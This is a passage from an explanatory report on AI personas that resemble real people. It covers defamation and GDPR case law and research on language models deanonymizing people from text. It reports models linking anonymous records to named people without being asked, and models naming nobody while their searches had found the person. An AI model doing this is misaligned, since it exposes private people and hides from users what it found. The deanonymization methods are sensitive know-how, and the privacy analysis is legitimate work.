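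A notice that a character is fictional discourages readers from looking for a real person, while a notice that an AI can make mistakes, like the warnings Riehl had seen, discourages them from believing what they read. Used alone, the warning about mistakes may even make identification easier, since a user can conclude that the character is a real woman with some wrong details. A label saying the character is AI-generated does neither, because software can generate text about real people.

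A notice probably won't help much if the character contradicts it in conversation. Grandpa Brian claimed to combine the lives of real retirees, so the model had in effect written its own "true story" card. Many briefs forbid the model to admit that it is playing a role, so a user who asks whether a story really happened may get a confident yes. An operator who wants the protection of fiction has to let the character step out of its role when someone asks.

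### The rower's invented crime

A user of the advice app asks the rower why she gave up the sport. The brief doesn't include a reason, so the model generates a story that she served eight months in prison for stealing from her rowing club, although the woman in Ormsquay has never stolen anything.

Her neighbours could recognize her from step (c) onwards, when the brief names the town, but under the Restatement they must also reasonably believe that the operator meant her. Someone who knows only about the bakery and the town might think the match is a coincidence, but the catchphrase makes that hard to accept. A neighbour could still conclude that the company had used details of her life and invented the theft, and so believe nothing false about her. Her claim depends on neighbours who suspect that the company knows something they don't. There will be fewer of them if the app calls the rower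 a fictional character, and more if the rower insists that her stories are true.

The number of readers depends on where the theft is recorded. If it appeared in a single conversation, only one user saw it, and the next may be told about a bad back instead of a prison term. An English court would probably find no serious harm unless that user lived in Ormsquay and repeated the story. If the operator added it to the brief, all of the app's users could hear it, including the 150 or so in Ormsquay, and that could be serious harm to a baker in a town of 9,000.

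In the United States she would have to prove negligence, or actual malice if a court treated a former Olympian as a public figure on her sport. The operator's best argument is that it had never heard of her, but it could not rely on that after receiving her first letter. In England the operator could be liable without fault, but could make an offer of amends. In Germany the close match and the seriousness of a prison term would both count in her favour, so the operator would have to either drop the catchphrase and change the bakery's location, or remove the theft. If the model had answered that she retired with a bad back, she would have no defamation claim in any of the three countries.

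## Data protection and people who can be identified indirectly

The woman in Ormsquay may have rights under data protection law even if the rower never defames her. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. A claimant doesn't need fame, a valuable face or a damaged reputation, and the law covers plain text as well as pictures and voices. An organization that handles personal data needs a legal ground for doing so, must usually tell the people concerned, and must sometimes correct or delete what it holds. These duties protect the woman only if the rower, or something used to create the rower, is personal data about her.

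### The definition, part by part

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

"Any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions as well as facts, and a line in a prompt as well as a photograph. It also includes false statements, since people's right to correct inaccurate data about themselves would otherwise be pointless. An invented prison sentence can therefore be personal data if it relates to someone identifiable.

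Information can "relate to" a person through its content, its purpose or its effect, and any one is enough. A medical file relates to the patient by its content. A log of a delivery van's movements relates to the driver by its purpose if the company keeps it to check on him. If the company keeps the log for another reason but he loses his job because of it, it relates to him by its effect.

A person is "identifiable" if someone can identify her directly, for example by name, or indirectly, through details such as her location or her economic, cultural or social identity. Recital 26, an explanatory passage that courts use to interpret the definition, limits this to means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", by the controller or anyone else (quoted in Korff 2025, a handbook for data protection officers). The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, in the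 rower's case the app's operator. The cost and time needed to identify someone and the available technology all matter, so a description that was anonymous when searching took a week may stop being anonymous when an AI agent can search in minutes.

A "natural person" is a living human being, which excludes companies and the dead, although EU countries may protect the dead in their own laws. If Grandpa Brian's story about his origins had been true, the dead Brian would have had no rights under the GDPR, but his daughter and any of the 99 other retirees who were still alive might have.

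### What four judgments added

In *Breyer* (2016), the German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The addresses changed from one connection to the next, and only the internet provider knew which customer had which address. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that they were still personal data for the government if it had a legal way to learn the visitor's name. After a cyberattack, for instance, it could ask the authorities to obtain the name from the provider. Data can therefore be personal even when no single person holds all the information needed to identify someone. But the means of identification must be "reasonably likely" to be used, and it is not if the law prohibits it or if it takes so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant.

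*Nowak* (2017) dealt with the words "relating to". Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The examining body said the script was not his personal data, but the court disagreed. According to Burges Salmon's *Pseudonymised data CJEU provides clarification on the concept of personal data*, the case established the test of content, purpose or effect. Nowak's answers showed what he knew and how he thought, the examiners used them to assess him, and the result affected his career. The examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner, so the same words can be personal data about two people.

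*OC v Commission* (2024) is the closest case to a persona's brief, because it concerned a detailed description of a person without her name. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, published a press release about a Greek "promising young scientist" whose father worked at the university that hosted her project. It accused her of fraud and gave the size of her grant (about €1.1 million), the agency that had awarded it and the number of researchers supposedly involved (more than 40). A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. She sued, and in 2022 the EU's General Court, the court below the Court of Justice, dismissed her claim. It reasoned that an average reader could not have identified her from the press release alone and that the journalist was a specialist who already knew of her.

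The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024) rejected that reasoning. Indirect identification always needs extra information, and it doesn't matter who supplies it. The law also doesn't limit whose recognition counts, so it was enough that colleagues who knew the scientist's career could have identified her, and she did not have to prove that any of them had. Strangers could also have found her, because the grant agency's website described about 70 projects in Greece and the court did not think that looking through them was a disproportionate effort.

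The court added that an accusation of fraud makes readers curious and leads them to investigate. On this reasoning, a persona's behaviour can affect whether the real person behind it is identifiable. More people will look for the woman behind the rower if the rower confesses to stealing from her club than if she only gives tips on sourdough.

The case went back to the General Court, which on 1 October 2025 ordered the Commission to pay the scientist €50,000, according to *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025) in the case database of the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* notes that the higher court had also faulted the General Court's first ruling for finding no inaccurate information in one paragraph of the press release.

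*EDPS v SRB* (2025) arose from the collapse of the bank Banco Popular Español in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte.

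The court held that coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers*). If Deloitte could not work out who had written a comment, even by cross-checking it with other information, the comment was not personal data for Deloitte. It remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the collecting body at the time of collection. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that identifiability depends on who holds the data.

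The judgment held that no further analysis is needed to show that a personal opinion relates to its author, because it expresses that person's thinking. If the rower's advice came from the woman's interviews, it would relate to her even if it contained nothing about her life. The court also cited *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023), an earlier case about vehicle identification numbers. A number that doesn't identify anyone to a carmaker can become personal data when the carmaker gives it to someone who can link it to the owner, and it is then indirectly personal data for the carmaker as well. Likewise, an operator that couldn't identify the woman might still be handling personal data if it published the rower to people who could.

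### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed to change this in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the wording reproduced by the National Law Review, information would not be personal data for an organization that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organization "merely because a potential subsequent recipient has means" to identify the person.

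Suppose the operator cut the rower's brief down to a woman who runs a bakery and says "The bread won't row itself". If no interview with the real woman were online, a search would not identify her, but her customers would recognize her at once. Under the vehicle-number case, the operator might be responsible for personal data because it had made the character available to those customers, but under the Commission's proposal it probably would not be. The change would have mattered most to people known only locally, because a company can easily identify a celebrity.

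The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed the new definition of personal data in February 2026. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* explains that they thought the proposal went beyond the court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept. They also objected to letting the Commission decide which data stop being personal once an organization has replaced names with codes. The objection about case law is sound at least for recipients of data, because the vehicle-number case made the carmaker responsible for what others could work out.

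The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, removed the new definition from their draft. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favours the Commission's approach, reports that the Council kept only a recital about the controller's "actual" capabilities. The commentary supports the recital as a safeguard against purely hypothetical means of identification, but criticises its absence from the binding text. The concern is reasonable, though *Breyer* already excludes means that would take disproportionate effort.

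A paper by the Council of the EU describes a new Article 29a that would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and require the EDPB to give an opinion on anonymization. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that, under a compromise draft of 3 September, coded data would not be personal data for an organization that could not identify the person, but the general definition of personal data would stay the same. An invented character has no coded file to decode, so this change would have little effect on most personas.

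The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that it keeps the existing definition of personal data, and that talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. Marina Kaljurand, who is helping to draft Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). The Commission's wording therefore has little chance of becoming law, and the 2018 definition still applies.

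### The motivated intruder

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), turns the phrase "reasonably likely" into a procedure. An organization that wants to treat information as anonymous imagines, or hires, a "motivated intruder" who tries to identify someone from it:

1. The intruder is reasonably competent and wants to succeed, but has no prior knowledge of the people concerned. A journalist, a stalker or an inquisitive local resident could have such a motive.
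2. The intruder may use the internet, libraries, public registers, newspaper archives and social media. Asking people who might know more is allowed, and so is advertising for information.
3. The intruder has no specialist equipment or hacking skills and does not commit crimes such as burglary.
4. The intruder succeeds by linking the information to a particular person with reasonable confidence. The ICO's 2012 code of practice added that an educated guess is not enough.

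The ICO also advises organizations to consider relatives, colleagues and others who do have prior knowledge. The intruder can question these people, which makes the distinction less important. In 2012 a UK tribunal considered a list of disciplinary cases at Magherafelt District Council, in Northern Ireland, that left out the employees' names. It accepted that a determined journalist could identify individuals, since the council was small and the journalist could ask people there. Somebody looking for the rower could do the same by phoning a few shops in Ormsquay.

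Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* describes the *SRB* judgment as closer to the ICO's approach than earlier assumptions in Europe had been. EU and British law may still differ over identification by neighbours, since *OC* treats people who know the claimant's background as ordinary members of the audience, whereas the British test starts from what a stranger could work out.

The procedure has a further limitation when the subject is a persona. In a test on real records, the organization knows whom each record describes and can check the intruder's answer, but a persona may not describe anyone. If an intruder names the woman in Ormsquay, the operator learns that the details can identify her, but not whether they are about her.

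### When the character is invented

Whether an invented character relates to the person it resembles depends partly on whether the information in question is the brief and any reference files the operator holds, the character it publishes, or the replies the character produces.

The brief and files are the easiest to classify. Notes on the woman's interviews relate to her through their content, and changing her name to an invented rower's doesn't stop them relating to her as long as someone could still make the link. A reference photograph of the actress Briony Monroe would be personal data about her even if the face generated from it looked like nobody. If a chef character is a composite of several cooks, each cook has a separate interest in the notes about himself. An operator can therefore have duties to people whom no user would recognize in the finished character. If the writer invented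 everything, the brief contains no information collected about the woman.

A finished character that copies her life relates to her for the same reason the notes do, if someone could still identify her despite the invented details.

It is harder to show that a character relates to a real person when the match is accidental. The best argument that it does comes from the test of effect, which does not depend on what the author knew. In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU regulators, said that information relates to people by effect if its use is likely to have an impact on their rights and interests. If people in Ormsquay take the rower to be their neighbour and start avoiding the bakery, the character affects the woman as a real description would.

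On the other side, the information in each of the four cases concerned a real person from the start: a website visitor, an exam candidate, a scientist or a shareholder. The parties disputed whether anyone could find that person, or whether the information was closely enough connected with them. A purely invented character has no such person behind it, so a reader who identifies the character as the woman in Ormsquay is mistaken. If matching were enough, a novelist who made up a left-handed dentist in a real village could owe a privacy notice to a dentist she had never heard of. An operator with a million personas as specific as the rower would have to search for everyone who matched one by accident before it could notify them, and would collect personal data about hundreds of strangers in the process.

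The second argument is stronger while nobody has connected the character with the woman, because so detailed a persona almost certainly fits nobody and an impact is therefore hardly "likely". It weakens once she has complained and the operator knows that her customers recognize her, because the operator is then choosing to keep using the description anyway. A court could reasonably hold that the character relates to her from that point. She would rarely have to concede that the match was accidental, because a match on both the town and the catchphrase is strong evidence that the details came from information about her.

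Each reply is new information and can relate to a person even if the brief does not. A user may ask the rower whether she is the woman from the Ormsquay bakery. If the model generates an in-character yes and then the story about stealing from the club, the reply is a statement about an identified person. The operator's staff did not write it, but the operator set the purpose of the service and chose the model, so it would have difficulty arguing that it is not the controller.

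### Accuracy and erasure

Controllers must keep personal data accurate "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. Under *Nowak*, a candidate can't use the right of correction to improve his exam answers, because the script is supposed to record what he wrote, mistakes included. The data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts. By the same logic, an invented theft is an error if the app presents the rower's stories as a real woman's experience, but not if users understand them to be fiction.

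General-purpose chatbots have no such defence. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also gave the correct number and sex of his children and his real home town, which made the false claim more credible. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf in 2025, arguing that a general warning about mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

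The woman could also ask the operator to erase the data, for example because it had no legal ground for using the data, or because she objected and it had no overriding reason to continue. The right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression. The operator might reply that it did not know who she was. Article 11 of the GDPR relieves controllers of most individual requests when they can show that they are unable to identify the person, unless the person provides the missing information. The woman could provide it by sending the operator a letter with one of her interviews enclosed.

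The operator can easily delete a brief, but if her catchphrase came from the model's training data, the model may produce it again when another brief asks for a baker who rows. The operator would also need to filter the replies, and the filter would have to store the catchphrase to detect it.

### Private and artistic use

The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption probably covers someone who writes a companion character modelled on a former partner and talks to it privately, even if the former partner would object. The company that provides the service cannot rely on the exemption.

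A user loses the household exemption by publishing the character. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had published web pages with light-hearted descriptions of her colleagues. The Court of Justice held that putting information on the internet for anyone to read is not a household activity. Sites that host characters written by their users may share the responsibility. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the court treated an online marketplace as a controller of the personal data in an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It required such sites to look for advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and to check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent. The ruling has not been tested on public galleries of sexual personas, but it poses a serious risk for companies that run them.

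Artistic and literary expression has a separate exemption. Article 85 requires each EU country to reconcile data protection with free expression, so the rules vary. In Britain, the controller must be working towards publication of the artistic material and must reasonably believe both that publication is in the public interest and that complying with the rule in question would be incompatible with the artistic purpose. A novelist can often meet these conditions, and a studio that writes a fixed part for a game character also has a fair claim. The operator of an advice app would struggle, since a private reply to one customer is hardly publication, and the app could still give advice if a recognizable town were removed from the brief.

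### Whether the model itself contains personal data

In December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, after the Irish regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The board answered that such a model isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The test covers all the means reasonably likely to be used, as in Recital 26.

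The board said that a model built to reproduce a person cannot be considered anonymous, and gave the example of a generative model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice. A LoRA file trained on pictures of one actress would presumably not be anonymous either. Whether a general model is anonymous depends on testing. If the model produces a real person's catchphrase only when asked for a baker who rows and lives in a harbour town, the catchphrase would be hard to find, because a tester would need to know to ask for that character.

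The Hamburg regulator had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that language models contain no personal data because they store statistical relations between fragments of words. On this view, people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. The disagreement matters less to the woman in Ormsquay than to the model's developer, because she has rights over output that relates to her under both views. Under the EDPB's view, she also has some claim against the model. In July 2025 the French regulator, the CNIL, advised developers of models trained on personal data to test whether those data can be extracted and to document the results.

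The opinion also covered legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets an organization use personal data without consent if its need outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Developers can sometimes rely on it, depending partly on what those people could reasonably expect. A baker who gives an interview to a local paper may expect strangers to read it, but probably not to hear an app speak as her. The Commission proposed adding a provision to the GDPR on using this ground for AI. The EDPB and the EDPS replied in February 2026 that this was unnecessary because the ground was already available, but the member states' September draft restored the provision.

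### The rower, for the operator and for a neighbour

Suppose again that the woman exists, and that public sources mention her rowing and her bakery.

| Step | Can the operator identify her? | Can a neighbour identify her? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Gruff retired athlete who gives advice | No | No, though some may think of her |
| (b) Former Olympic rower with a bakery | Probably, by searching | Yes, if they know she rowed |
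| (c) Lives in Ormsquay | Yes, with one search | Yes |
| (d) "The bread won't row itself" | Yes | Yes, and they will probably think the app copied her |

At step (a) there are too many retired athletes for either of them to do more than guess. At step (b) the operator has up to 600 rowers to check. That is more than the 70 projects in *OC*, but a language model can do most of the checking, and under the GDPR it doesn't matter that the operator has never tried. The operator could find two rower-bakers and be unable to tell from these details alone which one was meant. A neighbour who knows of only one will assume it is that person, and might be wrong.

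From step (c) onwards she is identifiable to both, and the dispute is then about whether the character relates to her. If the operator's staff worked from her interviews, it does, and their notes were personal data even while the published character was only a gruff retired athlete. If she was in the model's training data and nobody at the company knew, the character still repeats information about her. The operator's ignorance would affect a regulator's choice of penalty more than its decision on whether the character relates to her. If the match is a coincidence, her position is weak until she complains and uncertain afterwards.

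The neighbour has no obligations to her under the GDPR for talking to the rower or gossiping about it over the counter. A public post saying "this is our baker" is different, because it turns an indirect reference into a direct one for anyone who searches her name.

The woman can also use the GDPR to find out where the character came from, before she has proved anything. Article 15 lets people ask an organization whether it holds data about them and, if the data came from someone else, what the source was. The answer should reveal any notes, reference pictures or user prompts that mention or show her. It will be less useful if the details came from a model that the operator rents from another company, since the operator can truthfully reply that it doesn't know what the model was trained on.

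## Testing whether a written character points to someone

The woman in Ormsquay can object to the rower only once the app is using the character. Before then, the operator could give the brief to a language model and ask whether it describes a real person. Most of the evidence on how well this would work comes from privacy research, in which models try to name the people behind anonymous texts. The success rates do not carry over directly, because every text in those experiments has a real person behind it and most personas don't.

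### From hints to names

The early experiments used celebrities. Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine*, used 1,080 descriptions of 20 people famous in Britain, including Adele and David Beckham. Volunteers wrote the descriptions, and a program removed names, dates, places and other identifying words. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named the right person for 72.6% of the descriptions, compared with 26.4% for human readers. When it was wrong, it tended to name someone similar, confusing Judi Dench with Meryl Streep and Daniel Radcliffe with Daniel Craig.

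In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 ordinary Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, location and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. From a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The researchers determined the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers rather than with the facts of the users' lives. But readers of a persona would draw the same inferences, so a brief can reveal a home town without naming it.

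Knowing someone's city and job may not be enough to name them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a model with web search. The model named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who advertise their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

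The same team measured how quickly small cues add up. They had software match Reddit users' posts about films in a general forum with their posts in a specialist one, using only the films mentioned and the opinions expressed. When set so that 90% of its matches were right, the software found 3% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

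### Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. A model with web search found the publication in six cases. Some were dissertations, which identify the scientist because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

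Lermen and colleagues applied their own method to 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that they had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) then searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 people (3.4%) whom the model named consistently. Outsiders can't confirm any of these names because Anthropic has not published a list of participants.

Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They collected facts from web pages about 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, then had a model write an invented interview from each person's facts without giving the person's name. A persona based on a real person could be created in much the same way. Wen and Li tried 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. With web search switched off, three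 models still named the right person in 15% to 28%, using what they had learned in training. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models chose it 91% of the time, so finding the person was harder than recognizing them.

Fame did not make people easy to identify in this test. On average, the models identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, counting only answers they marked as highly confident. Wen and Li explain that few people share a professor's employer, research field and publications, whereas a whole cast shares a film credit. The invented interviews, which were about using AI at work, also included a smaller share of the known facts about actors than about journalists.

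Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, use "identifiability" for a narrower measure. They built personas of 17 members of the committee that sets US interest rates and asked each persona the same 30 questions about monetary policy. A simple classifier then had to match each answer to the right persona. Random guessing would be right 5.9% of the time. The classifier was right 13% of the time when the personas had only a biography, and 48% when they could also look up three of the member's real statements for each question. The score measures how much the personas differ from one another, not whether anyone would recognize the committee members. Picking one of 17 known people also takes only about four bits of information, far less than a stranger would need to pick the rower out of a whole country. But the result suggests that a person's opinions and phrasing can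 distinguish a persona more than a biography does, so a check that covers only the brief will miss part of the likeness.

### A checking procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of these experiments and the earlier method of counting candidates. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. List every cue in the brief, including what a reader could infer, such as a city from a local expression.
2. Separate the cues that many people share (gruff, retired) from the rare ones (an Olympic career, a small town, a catchphrase).
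3. Estimate the candidate set from how rare the cues are in combination.
4. Give the brief to a second model in a new session. Ask who the character is, which cues led to the answer and how sure the model is, and let it answer "nobody in particular". Repeat the question several times.
5. Remove or change one rare cue at a time and ask again.
6. Weigh the context. Did the user supply facts about someone they know? Did they intend a reference? Would the portrayal harm the person if others recognized her?
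7. Keep the character, blur it, ask the user about it, or decline to play it.

The second model needs a new session because the first session includes the user's request, and a request for a character "like my ex" could bias the model toward finding a likeness.

The last step depends on the findings from all the others:

| What the check finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Many people fit, and the second model names nobody | Keep |
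| The cues single someone out, but nobody intended a reference and the portrayal is harmless | Blur the rare cues |
| The user seems to have a particular person in mind | Ask who it is and what the character is for |
| The character points to a real private person and shows her committing crimes, having sex or being humiliated | Decline, or start again with different cues |

A satire of a politician points to its target on purpose, so a model that followed the table mechanically would wrongly stop to ask about it. The context step has to allow commentary on public figures, which the law often protects.

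### Which steps have evidence behind them

Wen and Li tested the question for the second model quite directly. For the six strongest combinations with web search, 18% to 45% of the names the models suggested were right. Of the names they marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were right. A model's stated confidence is therefore useful, but it needs separate testing for each model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro marked an answer "high", it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "very high".

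In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested a method similar to changing a cue and asking again. One model guessed a writer's personal attributes from a text, another rewrote the passages that had revealed them, and they repeated this process. GPT-4 could infer 87% of the attributes from the original texts of 426 Reddit profiles, 66% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked the obvious identifiers, and 45% after three rounds of guessing and rewriting.

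A model that rewrote the texts without seeing the guesses achieved less privacy in five rounds than the guided version did in two. The method worked best on the most specific details. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer only 1.3% of the cities but still 46% of the countries. That suits a persona, because a country rarely singles anyone out. But the method was tested only on hiding a writer's attributes, and hiding a name may be easier or harder.

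Changing details to false ones is less reliable. Wen and Li tried it on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee. On average the models had named 75% of these people, and the false details cut that to 34%. Some models noticed that a detail contradicted the others, dismissed it as a transcription error and kept their original answer. People may well do the same, and still recognize a rower whose bakery has been moved two towns along the coast.

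The other steps have less support. Sweeney and Golle could count people in census tables, but no table shows how many rowers bake, so a model often has to guess how many people fit the character. Weighing the context requires judging harm and intention, and two careful people could reach different answers.

### The rower and the former partner

Suppose the operator runs the rower's full brief, up to step (d), through the procedure. Many people share the cues "gruff", "retired" and "gives advice". The Olympic career, the bakery, Ormsquay and the catchphrase are rare, at least in combination. The expected number of matches is 0.0006 even without the catchphrase, so the brief would single out anyone who did match, and the second model's answer matters.

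Without web access, the second model will probably return "nobody in particular", because it can easily fail to retain a few local newspaper interviews from its training data. If the operator allows a search, the model may identify the woman within minutes.

Removing one cue at a time can then mislead the operator. Without the catchphrase, the town and the bakery still lead to her, and without the town, a search for the catchphrase still finds her interviews. Each test alone makes the missing cue look unimportant, so the operator also has to remove rare cues together. With both gone, she is still a former Olympic rower with a bakery, a description that would fit only about 1.2 people in the country.

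The next detail to blur is the Olympic career, which could become a past in club rowing. If 60,000 people in the country once rowed for a club and one in 500 of them runs a bakery, 120 people fit. If one in five of those lives in a harbour town, 24 remain. The character would then be a gruff former club rower who bakes by the sea, and her advice would be no worse. Some people in Ormsquay might still think of their neighbour, but a stranger could no longer find her from the character. Moving the rower to another real town would be a poor substitute, since the character might then point to a different baker.

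Suppose a user asks a companion app for a character based on "my ex", a primary school teacher who is always late and calls everyone "chief". Thousands of teachers may be habitually late, so the second model will not name anyone. But the user knows exactly who the character is, and so will their friends if the user shares it. The user has already said the character is based on a real person, and that context has to override the second model's answer. If the user wants to rehearse an apology in private, few people could be harmed. If they want to publish a character who begs to be taken back, or a sexual character, the app's model has a strong reason to decline. Asking what the character is for would often distinguish these cases, though some users would lie.

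### People the model doesn't know

The former partner's case shows the most serious gap in the procedure, which is that a model can identify only people who appear in its training data or in search results, while neighbours may recognise people who don't. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) makes a similar point about AI copies of people. The degree of likeness depends on who is judging and for how long, and a stranger, a colleague and a spouse are "different instruments" for judging it.

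Most of the experiments overstate how well a model could identify private people. Patsakis and Lykousas used only celebrities, and everyone in Wen and Li's test had chosen to appear under their own name online. The success rate was much lower in a small test on more ordinary material, which Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They selected 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained personal information, removed the direct identifiers and gave them to a model with web search. The model identified one person, from at most 12 possible users in the researchers' own circle. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the writer down to a broad group.

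"Nobody in particular" is therefore evidence that strangers wouldn't recognize the character, but very little evidence about whether people in Ormsquay would. A model with web search works much like the "motivated intruder" that British regulators imagine, but it can't telephone the shops in Ormsquay and ask. The candidate estimate partly fills this gap, because it doesn't depend on the model identifying anyone. A town of 9,000 people in a brief is a warning sign even if the second model has no information about anyone who lives there. A cautious operator could ban personas that combine a small real place with a distinctive job.

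### False alarms

The opposite error is to name someone when the character is invented. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how often a name is right when some of the texts have no match at all:

share of names that are right = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

For personas, π is the share that copy a real person. When a persona is a copy, T is how often the model names the right person and M is how often it names a wrong one. F is how often the model names someone when the character is invented.

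Suppose an operator checks 10,000 personas, with T at 40%, M at 2% and F at 3%. The first two figures are close to what Wen and Li measured for the confident answers of one of their best models, and the third is a guess. The result depends heavily on how many of the personas are copies:

| Personas that copy a real person | Right names | Wrong names | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
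| 5,000 (50%) | 2,000 | 250 | 89% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 400 | 290 | 58% |
| 100 (1%) | 40 | 299 | 12% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 4 | 300 | 1% |

If one persona in 100 were a copy of a real person, a model that looks reliable when every text has a real person behind it would be wrong seven times out of eight. It would also miss 60 of every 100 copies.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more copies. In a test on Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues could keep 90% of the software's identifications correct even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, but the software then identified only about 9% of the profiles that had one. Those profiles drew on many comments, while a persona's brief may be only a paragraph long.

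Repeating the question helps too. In their study of the real interviews, Wen and Li accepted a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. Of the 72 interviews for which the model had named somebody, 42 passed. Repetition removes answers that vary by chance, but not answers based on a stereotype. If a model associates retired bakers with one television chef, it may name that chef every time.

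The search can also find the wrong kind of source. In Wen and Li's first pass, it gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but 60 of those answers were the published dataset itself instead of a person. Similarly, an operator who checks the rower after launch could get the app's own page as the best match.

How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. Replacing "Ormsquay" with "a harbour town" has almost no downside for the operator, so it is reasonable even if only 12% of the alarms are correct. Refusing to play the character on the same evidence would usually be a mistake.

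### Searches and refusals

Searching the web to check a character intrudes on the people the check is meant to protect. To find out whether a fictional baker who rows resembles anyone, the model reads about real bakers, and its log may then link a real woman's name to a character that has nothing to do with her.

Models sometimes link anonymous records to a named person without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables of invented records, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. The user asked a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. On average, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's two records in 77% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 13%. A model with web access and a persona's brief might also look for a real person who matches it, even when the user only wants a conversation.

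Telling the model to protect privacy changes its answers more than its searches. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, the average share of people correctly named fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model named nobody, the right name had appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no correct names under the instruction, but its searches found the right person for 62% of the interviews.

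An instruction to protect privacy also makes the check unreliable. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named 95% of the people without the instruction and none with it. An operator whose second model had this instruction could wrongly conclude that nearly every brief was safe. The question therefore needs to let the model decline to answer, as a separate option from answering that the character matches no real person.

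A sensible compromise is to run the first check without web access, ask only whether the character points to a real person and which details do so, and store no names. The operator could then search only when a character fits few real people and the story is damaging, since missing a real person would do the most harm in those cases. This would still miss some private people, but it would avoid searches for real people who resemble harmless characters.

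Privacy instructions can also make a model worse at its task. In another version of the test by Ko and colleagues, the user said they suspected a named customer of posting anonymous reviews and asked the model to find the records. A privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's rate of linking the records from 98% to 3%, but its score for completing the task also fell, from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, so the drop depends a good deal on the model.

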